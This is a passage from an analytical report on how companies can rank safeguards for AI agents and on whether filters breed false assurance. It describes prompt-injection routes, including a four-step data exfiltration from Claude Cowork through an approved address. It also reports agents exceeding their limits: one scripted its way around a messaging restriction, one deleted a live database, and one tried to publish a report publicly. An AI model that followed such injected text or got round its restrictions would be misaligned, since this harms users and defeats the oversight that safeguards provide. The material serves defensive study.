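The first is a chatbot that answers product questions on a shop's website, with no tools and no access to private data. Limiting recipients would prevent no losses because the chatbot can only message the customer, and recoverable deletion wouldn't help because it can't delete anything. The main losses come from customers who provoke it into offensive answers and from wrong information about prices or returns. Filters on user messages and replies should come first because they are cheap and check the text where these problems appear. A fixed page of approved answers about refunds might come next. Putting filters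 first would stop being good advice if the company connected the chatbot to customer accounts.

The second is a team of coding agents at a software company. One agent plans the work, several write code, and another runs tests. Their users are employees who could mostly do the same damage by hand, so filtering what they type would prevent little loss. Hostile text is more likely to arrive in bug reports, documentation and downloaded packages. The largest losses would come from stolen credentials or a malicious release that reaches customers.

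In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads instructions in a code repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. OpenAI's solution is to let the agent propose changes but not merge them, and to have the repository block unsafe ones. Many code-hosting services already offer such rules, so setting them up may take only a few hours. These rules would probably come first, along with a sandbox that holds no publishing credentials. Recoverable deletion would add little for the code, since version control keeps old copies, but it could matter a great deal for a live database.

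The priority of checks on messages between the coding agents depends on what each agent has permission to do. If all the agents work in the same sandbox with the same access, an agent can't do anything by misleading another that it couldn't do alone. If only the testing agent can reach the production servers, another agent could affect those servers by misleading it, so a check on the handover to the testing agent becomes much more valuable.

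### Simpler rules

Many teams will not do these calculations, so a rule they can apply in an hour may be more useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the best known of these. It states that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

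An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check. The rule breaks the path an attacker has to follow, from a hostile input to private data to an outside effect. Meta intends it to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could comply in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without access to any sensitive data, which removes B. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

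The accounts assistant has all three properties. It needs both outside mail and the company's records, so only the third solution, the recipient limit, is practical. The first calculation also put this limit first, but here the team needed no estimates to find it. When the limit costs 10, however, the two methods give different answers. Meta's rule would require a person to supervise the assistant until the limit is ready, while following the calculation would mean installing a mail filter and accepting the remaining risk in the meantime. Supervision is safer if a clerk has time for it, and the department could have included it in the calculation as another safeguard.

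Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule therefore provides no reason to install recoverable deletion, the second choice in the first calculation. The agent that deleted a live database at Replit was not following hostile text, so a similar agent could satisfy the rule and still cause the same loss.

Meta acknowledges that the rule is also hard to apply to background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Agents triggered by incoming email are often of this kind. Teams of agents are difficult too. The accounts assistant might read outside mail but be unable to make payments, and hand work to a payments agent that never reads outside mail. Both agents seem to comply, but a hostile email could still reach the payments agent through the handover. The company would have to treat messages from the accounts assistant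 as untrustworthy inputs too.

Another simple method multiplies likelihood by impact. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses it to compare protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. Each threat gets a score from 1 to 3 for likelihood and another for impact. A product of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. This method is quick, but losses of 60 and 600 could both receive a 3 for impact. The ranking also ignores the cost of reducing each threat.

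A third approach is to protect against the worst outcome first, as OpenAI's impact-first checklist does. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies similar reasoning inside a single agent that schedules machine maintenance. An attacker who makes an urgent repair look routine could cause a failure costing $50,000. Errors in other fields, such as a wrong part number, cost about $100 to $2,000, and staff can correct them on the next visit. *ConfGuard* therefore concentrates its strongest protection on the urgency rating. That is sensible if errors are about equally common in every field, but $2,000 errors would cost more in total if they were more than 25 times as frequent as $50,000 ones.

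Cost can change a ranking like this considerably. In the expert survey by Gekker and colleagues, only two of the ten most important priorities were also among the ten most cost-effective. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance but were not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The survey counted difficulty and coordination as costs, and its cost-effectiveness score also accounted for how much work others were already doing, so a single company might still find narrow permissions quite cheap.

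### Two precedents from ordinary cybersecurity

Security teams had to decide what to fix first long before AI agents, and two American organisations used data about real attacks to do it. One of them, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2021. Government departments had been dealing with thousands of software flaws, many of them severe in theory, but attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies, made the exploited flaws the top priority and set a default deadline of two weeks for repairing newer ones.

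In June, CISA (2026) replaced this approach with one that considers whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group. The method explicitly allowed another 60% to wait until the next system upgrade, which frees time for urgent work.

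The second precedent sorts defences instead of flaws. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) first divided its recommended safeguards into three groups by cost and difficulty. It then used industry reports to list the techniques attackers use in the five most common types of attack, such as ransomware, and checked which safeguards defend against each technique. The cheapest and easiest group covered 77% of the techniques, and all three groups together covered 91%.

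This is good evidence that quick wins can come first, because CIS compared its cheap group with observed attacks instead of assuming it was enough. But the percentages are shares of techniques, not of losses, so the 23% that the cheap group leaves uncovered could include the techniques behind the most expensive attacks. The model also doesn't estimate how often a safeguard would fail against a technique it covers. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) announced a third version of the model, due this year, that adds the stage of an attack at which each safeguard acts.

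### What agents lack

Security flaws in AI agents fit CISA's catalogue poorly. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. An accounts assistant's excessive access has no identifier, and prompt injection in general has no remedy comparable to a software update. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, had an identifier and a fix, but it would have failed the evidence requirement because Microsoft reported no affected customers.

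CIS's method is a better model for agents because it works with types of attack instead of individual flaws. CIS (2026) extended its controls to language models and agents in April, in guides written with two security vendors. There are also catalogues of techniques for attacking AI systems, including MITRE ATLAS, which OpenAI recommends for testing. But data is missing on which techniques attackers use against agents, how often, and with what losses.

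Estimating the value of a recipient limit requires knowing how many companies run email assistants with and without one, how many hostile emails each group receives, and how much each successful attack costs. Current records rarely include any of this, but a company's own logs can partly make up for it, for example by showing how many messages go to new recipients.

### Attackers who change route

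Even good data describes how attackers behaved before the company installed its safeguards. Attacks, unlike accidental deletions, can change in response to a safeguard. An attacker who finds email blocked may put the same instruction in a shared document or a calendar invitation. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that attackers can shift their attention to the remaining cases, so removing part of the estimated risk does not reduce actual attacks by the same fraction.

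This matters most for safeguards that inspect one route. In the second example, the mail filter removes a loss of 30 and comes first. If half of that loss returned through shared documents, the filter would remove a loss of only 15. Its score would fall from 15 to 7.5, behind recoverable deletion and the user-message filter. If slightly more than half returned, the recipient limit at a cost of 10 would also come before it.

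The recipient limit is less affected when attackers change their route, because it applies to the outgoing message however the hostile instruction arrived. OpenAI similarly advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. But attackers can also change their aim. If the assistant can't write to strangers, an attacker might have it send false bank details to a genuine customer, or hide data in a link that someone's browser opens automatically. A company can allow for this by repeating the calculation with part of each prevented loss moved to the least protected route or effect. If the first choice stays the same, the company can proceed with more confidence, and if not, it should look for a safeguard that covers both routes or effects.

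## Whether early filters create false assurance as autonomy grows

The calculation of expected losses assumed that the accounts assistant keeps the same job after the department installs a safeguard. But false assurance from a filter could lead a manager to expand that job, and the company could then lose more than it did before.

There is good evidence that people overrate some safeguards on agents, and some evidence that feeling protected makes people less careful. But the evidence doesn't show that filters have left organisations worse off than they would have been without them.

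### Three separate claims

The worry about false assurance combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Organisations overrate filters.** To test this, a researcher could ask managers what share of attacks their filter stops, then attack the same system and measure the share.
- **Overrating a filter leads them to grant more access or autonomy.** This needs a comparison of similar companies with and without a filter, or of managers who see accurate and inflated figures for the same filter.
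- **The extra access causes more harm than the filter prevents.** This needs a record of losses with the filter and an estimate of what the same company would have lost without it.

A company can overestimate its filter and still benefit from it. If a manager believes that a filter stops 99% of hostile emails but it actually stops 80%, the filter still removes most of the danger unless the assistant's job grows a great deal.

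### How much growth would cancel the benefit

Let *E* be the number of attacks that reach the agent in a year and *D* the average damage when one succeeds. Without a filter, the expected loss is proportional to *E* × *D*. A filter that misses a share *m* of attacks reduces it to *m* × *E* × *D*. If attacks and damage later grow to *E*′ and *D*′, the loss exceeds its starting level only when:

(*E*′ × *D*′) ÷ (*E* × *D*) > 1/*m*

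If the filter misses 5% of hostile emails, expected losses return to their level before the filter once exposure times damage has grown twentyfold. The department would reach that point if the assistant received five times as many hostile emails and each successful attack did four times as much damage.

Some of that growth would have happened without the filter. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 emails a month when the department installs the filter and 30,000 two years later, with the same share of hostile emails and the same damage from each. The expected loss is now 1.5 times what it was before the filter. But if the department would have reached 25,000 emails anyway, the loss without the filter would have been 25 times the original. The filter increased exposure only 1.2-fold, and the department is far better off with it.

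When a filter covers only a small part of what can go wrong, a much smaller increase in use cancels its benefit. In the earlier example with a total yearly loss of 120, the filter on user messages removes 8 and leaves 112. If the department used the assistant 10% more because of that filter, and every loss grew in proportion, the expected loss would be about 123, more than the 120 with no filter. The filter on incoming mail leaves 90, so use would have to grow by a third to cancel its benefit. False assurance from a filter on a minor route can therefore do more harm than false assurance from one on a major route, even if the first filter is excellent and the second is mediocre.

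### How a company could come to overrate a filter

Dashboards usually count what a filter blocked, and that count includes false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode's classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll-software company, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same number. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call for an earlier version. At that rate, if errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

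The dashboard also leaves out the attacks that got through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that when hostile content makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A manager could see hundreds of blocked attempts and no recorded failures even if the filter missed half the attacks.

Audits can also mislead if they confirm that a safeguard exists without testing what it stops. In an example from Anthropic, a GitHub connector passes malware checks but then loads a document containing hostile instructions into the model's context. The audit covered the connector but not the documents it would load.

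A company may also test a filter on a chatbot and then rely on it for an agent with tools. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters could recognise an unsafe tool call before it ran. Two filters designed for chat, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, caught 81% and 85% of unsafe calls in a set of harmful user requests, but only 22% and 2% on AgentDojo, where the attack is hidden in the data the agent reads. A filter that Mou and colleagues trained to judge tool calls caught 89% on AgentDojo, so the problem was using chat filters for a different job.

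Other results are more favorable to text filters. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested four models on 400 scenarios involving tools. Checking only text reduced unsafe actions from 10.6% to 8.1%, while checking the proposed tool calls reduced them to 7.7%. The small difference between the two methods could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check worked much better than the tool check, because when that model refused in words it also tended not to act. But GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on the text tests and took unsafe actions twice as often. Verma and colleagues work for a company that makes such safeguards.

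Testing safeguards on one action at a time can also mislead. The best safeguard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, judged about 80% of single actions correctly but did substantially worse on actions from full tasks with added hazards. The paper warns that safeguards that do well on single actions may barely change the final outcome.

Months of use without an incident can also create confidence. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found no violations when models worked as chatbots, but it found failures once the models had tools and faced deliberately stressful situations. Ordinary work rarely combines an ambiguous request, pressure to finish and the power to act, so a company may conclude that its agent is safe before the agent has faced all three at once.

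These studies show how a company could overrate a filter, but none compared the protection managers believed they had with the protection measured.

### Approval by habit

The evidence of misplaced trust is much stronger for human approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that many people stop reading the requests. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

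The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Human testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. The testers were not working on their own code, and developers might take more care when their own database is at risk. Still, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has an interest in a result that favours its classifier.

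Software developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the permission request gave too little information, such as a routine-looking command to run a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

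Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a considered preference. This matters when a company decides whether to extend an agent's autonomy. If clerks have approved 990 of the accounts assistant's last 1,000 payments, the manager may conclude that the assistant is 99% reliable and remove the approval step, but the clerks could equally have stopped checking.

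Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Many of these rejections probably concern how to do the job rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

The table applies the break-even formula to these results. Each row covers only the kind of harm in that test.

| Safeguard and test | Share missed | Growth that cancels the benefit |
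|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, harmful user requests (Mou and colleagues) | 19% | 5.4 times |
| Llama Guard 3, attacks hidden in data (Mou and colleagues) | 78% | 1.3 times |
| Qwen3Guard, attacks hidden in data (Mou and colleagues) | 98% | 1.02 times |
| Auto mode's classifier, dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Auto mode's classifier, earlier version, 52 real actions that went too far (Anthropic) | 17% | 5.9 times |
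| Human testers, dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 86% | 1.2 times |
| Human testers after 50 or more requests (Anthropic) | 95% | 1.05 times |

The break-even figure of 5.9 is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. The true miss rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%, which puts the break-even anywhere from three to eleven times. It is more certain that a classifier that inspects actions leaves a lot of room for autonomy to grow, while a tired reviewer or a chat filter facing hidden instructions leaves almost none.

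### How fast autonomy is growing

People are giving agents more freedom, at least in software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before stopping or being interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

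New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had evidently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be a sensible way to supervise. This works less well for the accounts assistant, because nobody is watching when an email arrives at night.

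Many users no longer routinely approve each action an agent takes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also reported that by August, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

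Harder tasks get less supervision. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. About 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see safeguards that customers apply elsewhere in their systems.

Filters account for little of this growth. The longest stretches grew longer and the rate of full auto-approval rose while Claude Code still asked for approval by default, months before the classifier became standard. Anthropic suggests that users were gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work as the product improved.

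Some teams also expand autonomy knowing the risks. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that everyone knows it is dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". More accurate information about its filter would not help a company like that, because the problem is its incentives.

### Does protection make people take more risks?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. Direct evidence of it in cybersecurity is limited. In a laboratory experiment on watching for intrusions, participants monitored less well when their security improved. The effect was significant but cancelled only part of the benefit. This suggests that protection changes behaviour without leaving people worse off overall.

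Jardine (2020) is more pessimistic. *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* tests a version of risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they accept. This version predicts that new security products can make outcomes worse in the short run and have little or no effect in the long run. Survey data from 1,072 people suggested that these predictions were plausible, but Jardine presents the test as preliminary. It is hard to separate cause from effect in such a survey, because an infection may lead someone to buy antivirus software.

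*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment with agents. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

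People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every case, yet they felt just as much in control. Most rule-writers had chosen "ask", but when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the problem.

Other explanations are possible. People who object strongly to an action may have chosen "never", which leaves more permissive people answering the requests. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so assignment was not fully random. Participants couldn't give the agent more access, so the experiment tested whether they became less vigilant but not whether they would expand the agent's job.

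In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 55% said the same when safeguards constrained risky actions. Granting more access inside a working sandbox is reasonable. It becomes false assurance only when the developer thinks the sandbox is more restrictive than it is.

Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It describes this as a deliberate choice. It says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, even as the damage a failure could do keeps growing, and that the benefits of using agents increasingly justify the risk. Safeguards clearly contributed to wider access in this case, but that doesn't show that Anthropic overrated them.

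### The case for quick wins

The alternative to a filter is often no check at all. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to turn the checks off entirely. A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands is a large improvement for those engineers, and it also improves on a human reviewer who misses 86%. Exposure to dangerous commands, multiplied by the damage each one does, would have to grow almost eightfold (86% ÷ 11%) before the classifier's misses did more harm than the reviewer's. Users of auto mode on company plans completed about 25% more code changes, which is far less than eightfold growth even if the classifier caused all of the increase.

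A classifier can also catch mistakes that are hard to write a fixed rule for. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a legitimate role that gave full control of the cloud account. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public site instead. The classifier blocked both actions.

Engineers can use the filter's log to decide what to restrict permanently. If the filter keeps blocking attempts to email unknown addresses, the department has a good reason to build the recipient limit, and it has real cases to test the limit with. Until the limit is ready, the filter protects the company, which matters most when the limit takes months to build.

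Evidence from real use also gives the classifier some support. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the closest evidence to a comparison of actual harm. However, users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged a larger share of auto mode sessions, the gap across all sessions could be smaller or even reversed.

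Good test results deserve some caution. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download some files before running a test, and the download tool secretly steals data. Each step looks like ordinary development work.

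This is a stronger case for a classifier that checks actions just before they happen than for the filter on typed messages that many companies install first. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the legitimate user and looked like routine work, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack.

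### Limits and sandboxes can mislead too

Authority limits can also create false assurance if nobody checks them, and the consequences may be worse because people rely on them more. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%. This is a benefit when the sandbox works, but if it has a gap, the agent can use it with far less human review.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had such a gap. It ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needed in order to work. An outside researcher showed how to get data out anyway:

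1. The attacker puts a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. It uploads other files from the folder to Anthropic's service, using the attacker's key.
4. The network control sees an approved address and lets the upload through.

The list of addresses worked as designed, but the designers had not considered everything someone could do at an approved address. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential. A recipient limit on the accounts assistant could have the same weakness if one approved address is a shared mailbox that outsiders can read.

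A limit can also block one route and leave another open. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox must restrict both files and network access. A manipulated agent can send out sensitive files if the network is unrestricted, or tamper with the system to regain network access if files are unrestricted. Other checks come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a project's code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

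Agents sometimes find gaps in restrictions themselves. In a case from *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Isolation can also make such behaviour harder to notice. Companies that use Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so they had to collect the logs afterwards.

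A limit that doesn't work has a miss rate of 100%, so its break-even is 1 and any autonomy granted because of it increases the expected loss. Anthropic's test machines, for example, were supposed to be offline but weren't. But a company can test a limit directly, such as by trying to pay an account that isn't on record.

### Tying autonomy to evidence

The practical remedy is to allow each increase in autonomy only after a test shows that the safeguards prevent harm. OpenAI recommends checking this at the affected system and recording blocked attempts separately from harmful effects that went through. For the accounts assistant, the useful figure is how many test payments reached a false account, because a count of suspicious emails doesn't measure lost money.

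The table gives an example of such gates.

| Proposed step | Evidence needed first | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|
| Send routine replies unattended | In 60 tests with hostile emails, no message reaches an address outside the supplier records | A real message reaches an unknown address |
| Request payments that a clerk approves | Clerks refuse nearly all planted requests with false account numbers | Clerks begin to miss planted requests |
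| Pay small invoices unattended | The payment system refuses every test payment to an unrecorded account, and staff can stop a payment already under way | Any payment to an unrecorded account |

A safeguard that misses 5% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing 60 independent tests (0.95^60), so passing all 60 is reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To support a rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 tests, all passed. The tests must also resemble the attacks the assistant will face, so 300 typed messages would not measure how well the safeguard catches attacks that arrive by email.

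A company can measure how well its approval step works by planting false requests, the same method as in Anthropic's experiment. The payment system can show a clerk a false account number and cancel the transaction whatever the clerk decides. If clerks miss most of the planted requests, the company shouldn't count their approval as protection when it decides what the assistant may do next.

Permission can also expire by default, and OpenAI prefers such time-limited grants to permanent ones. With a time-limited grant, someone has to produce new evidence to keep the assistant running unattended. In auto mode, Claude Code automatically goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Users may pay more attention to a request that follows these refusals than to the fiftieth routine one, though Anthropic gives no figures on this.

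Testing and repairing a safeguard appears to improve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Apollo then retested it with attacks including some Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which raises the break-even from about eight times to fourteen. The attacks were artificial, so the rates in ordinary use will differ.

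There is less evidence for expansion gates, the rules about when to extend an agent's autonomy. OpenAI offers no data on whether companies that use them have fewer incidents, and the Apollo exercise tested a classifier rather than a gate. A company with many agents could test whether gates reduce harm by introducing them for a randomly chosen half and comparing the two groups' rates of completed harmful actions per thousand tasks.
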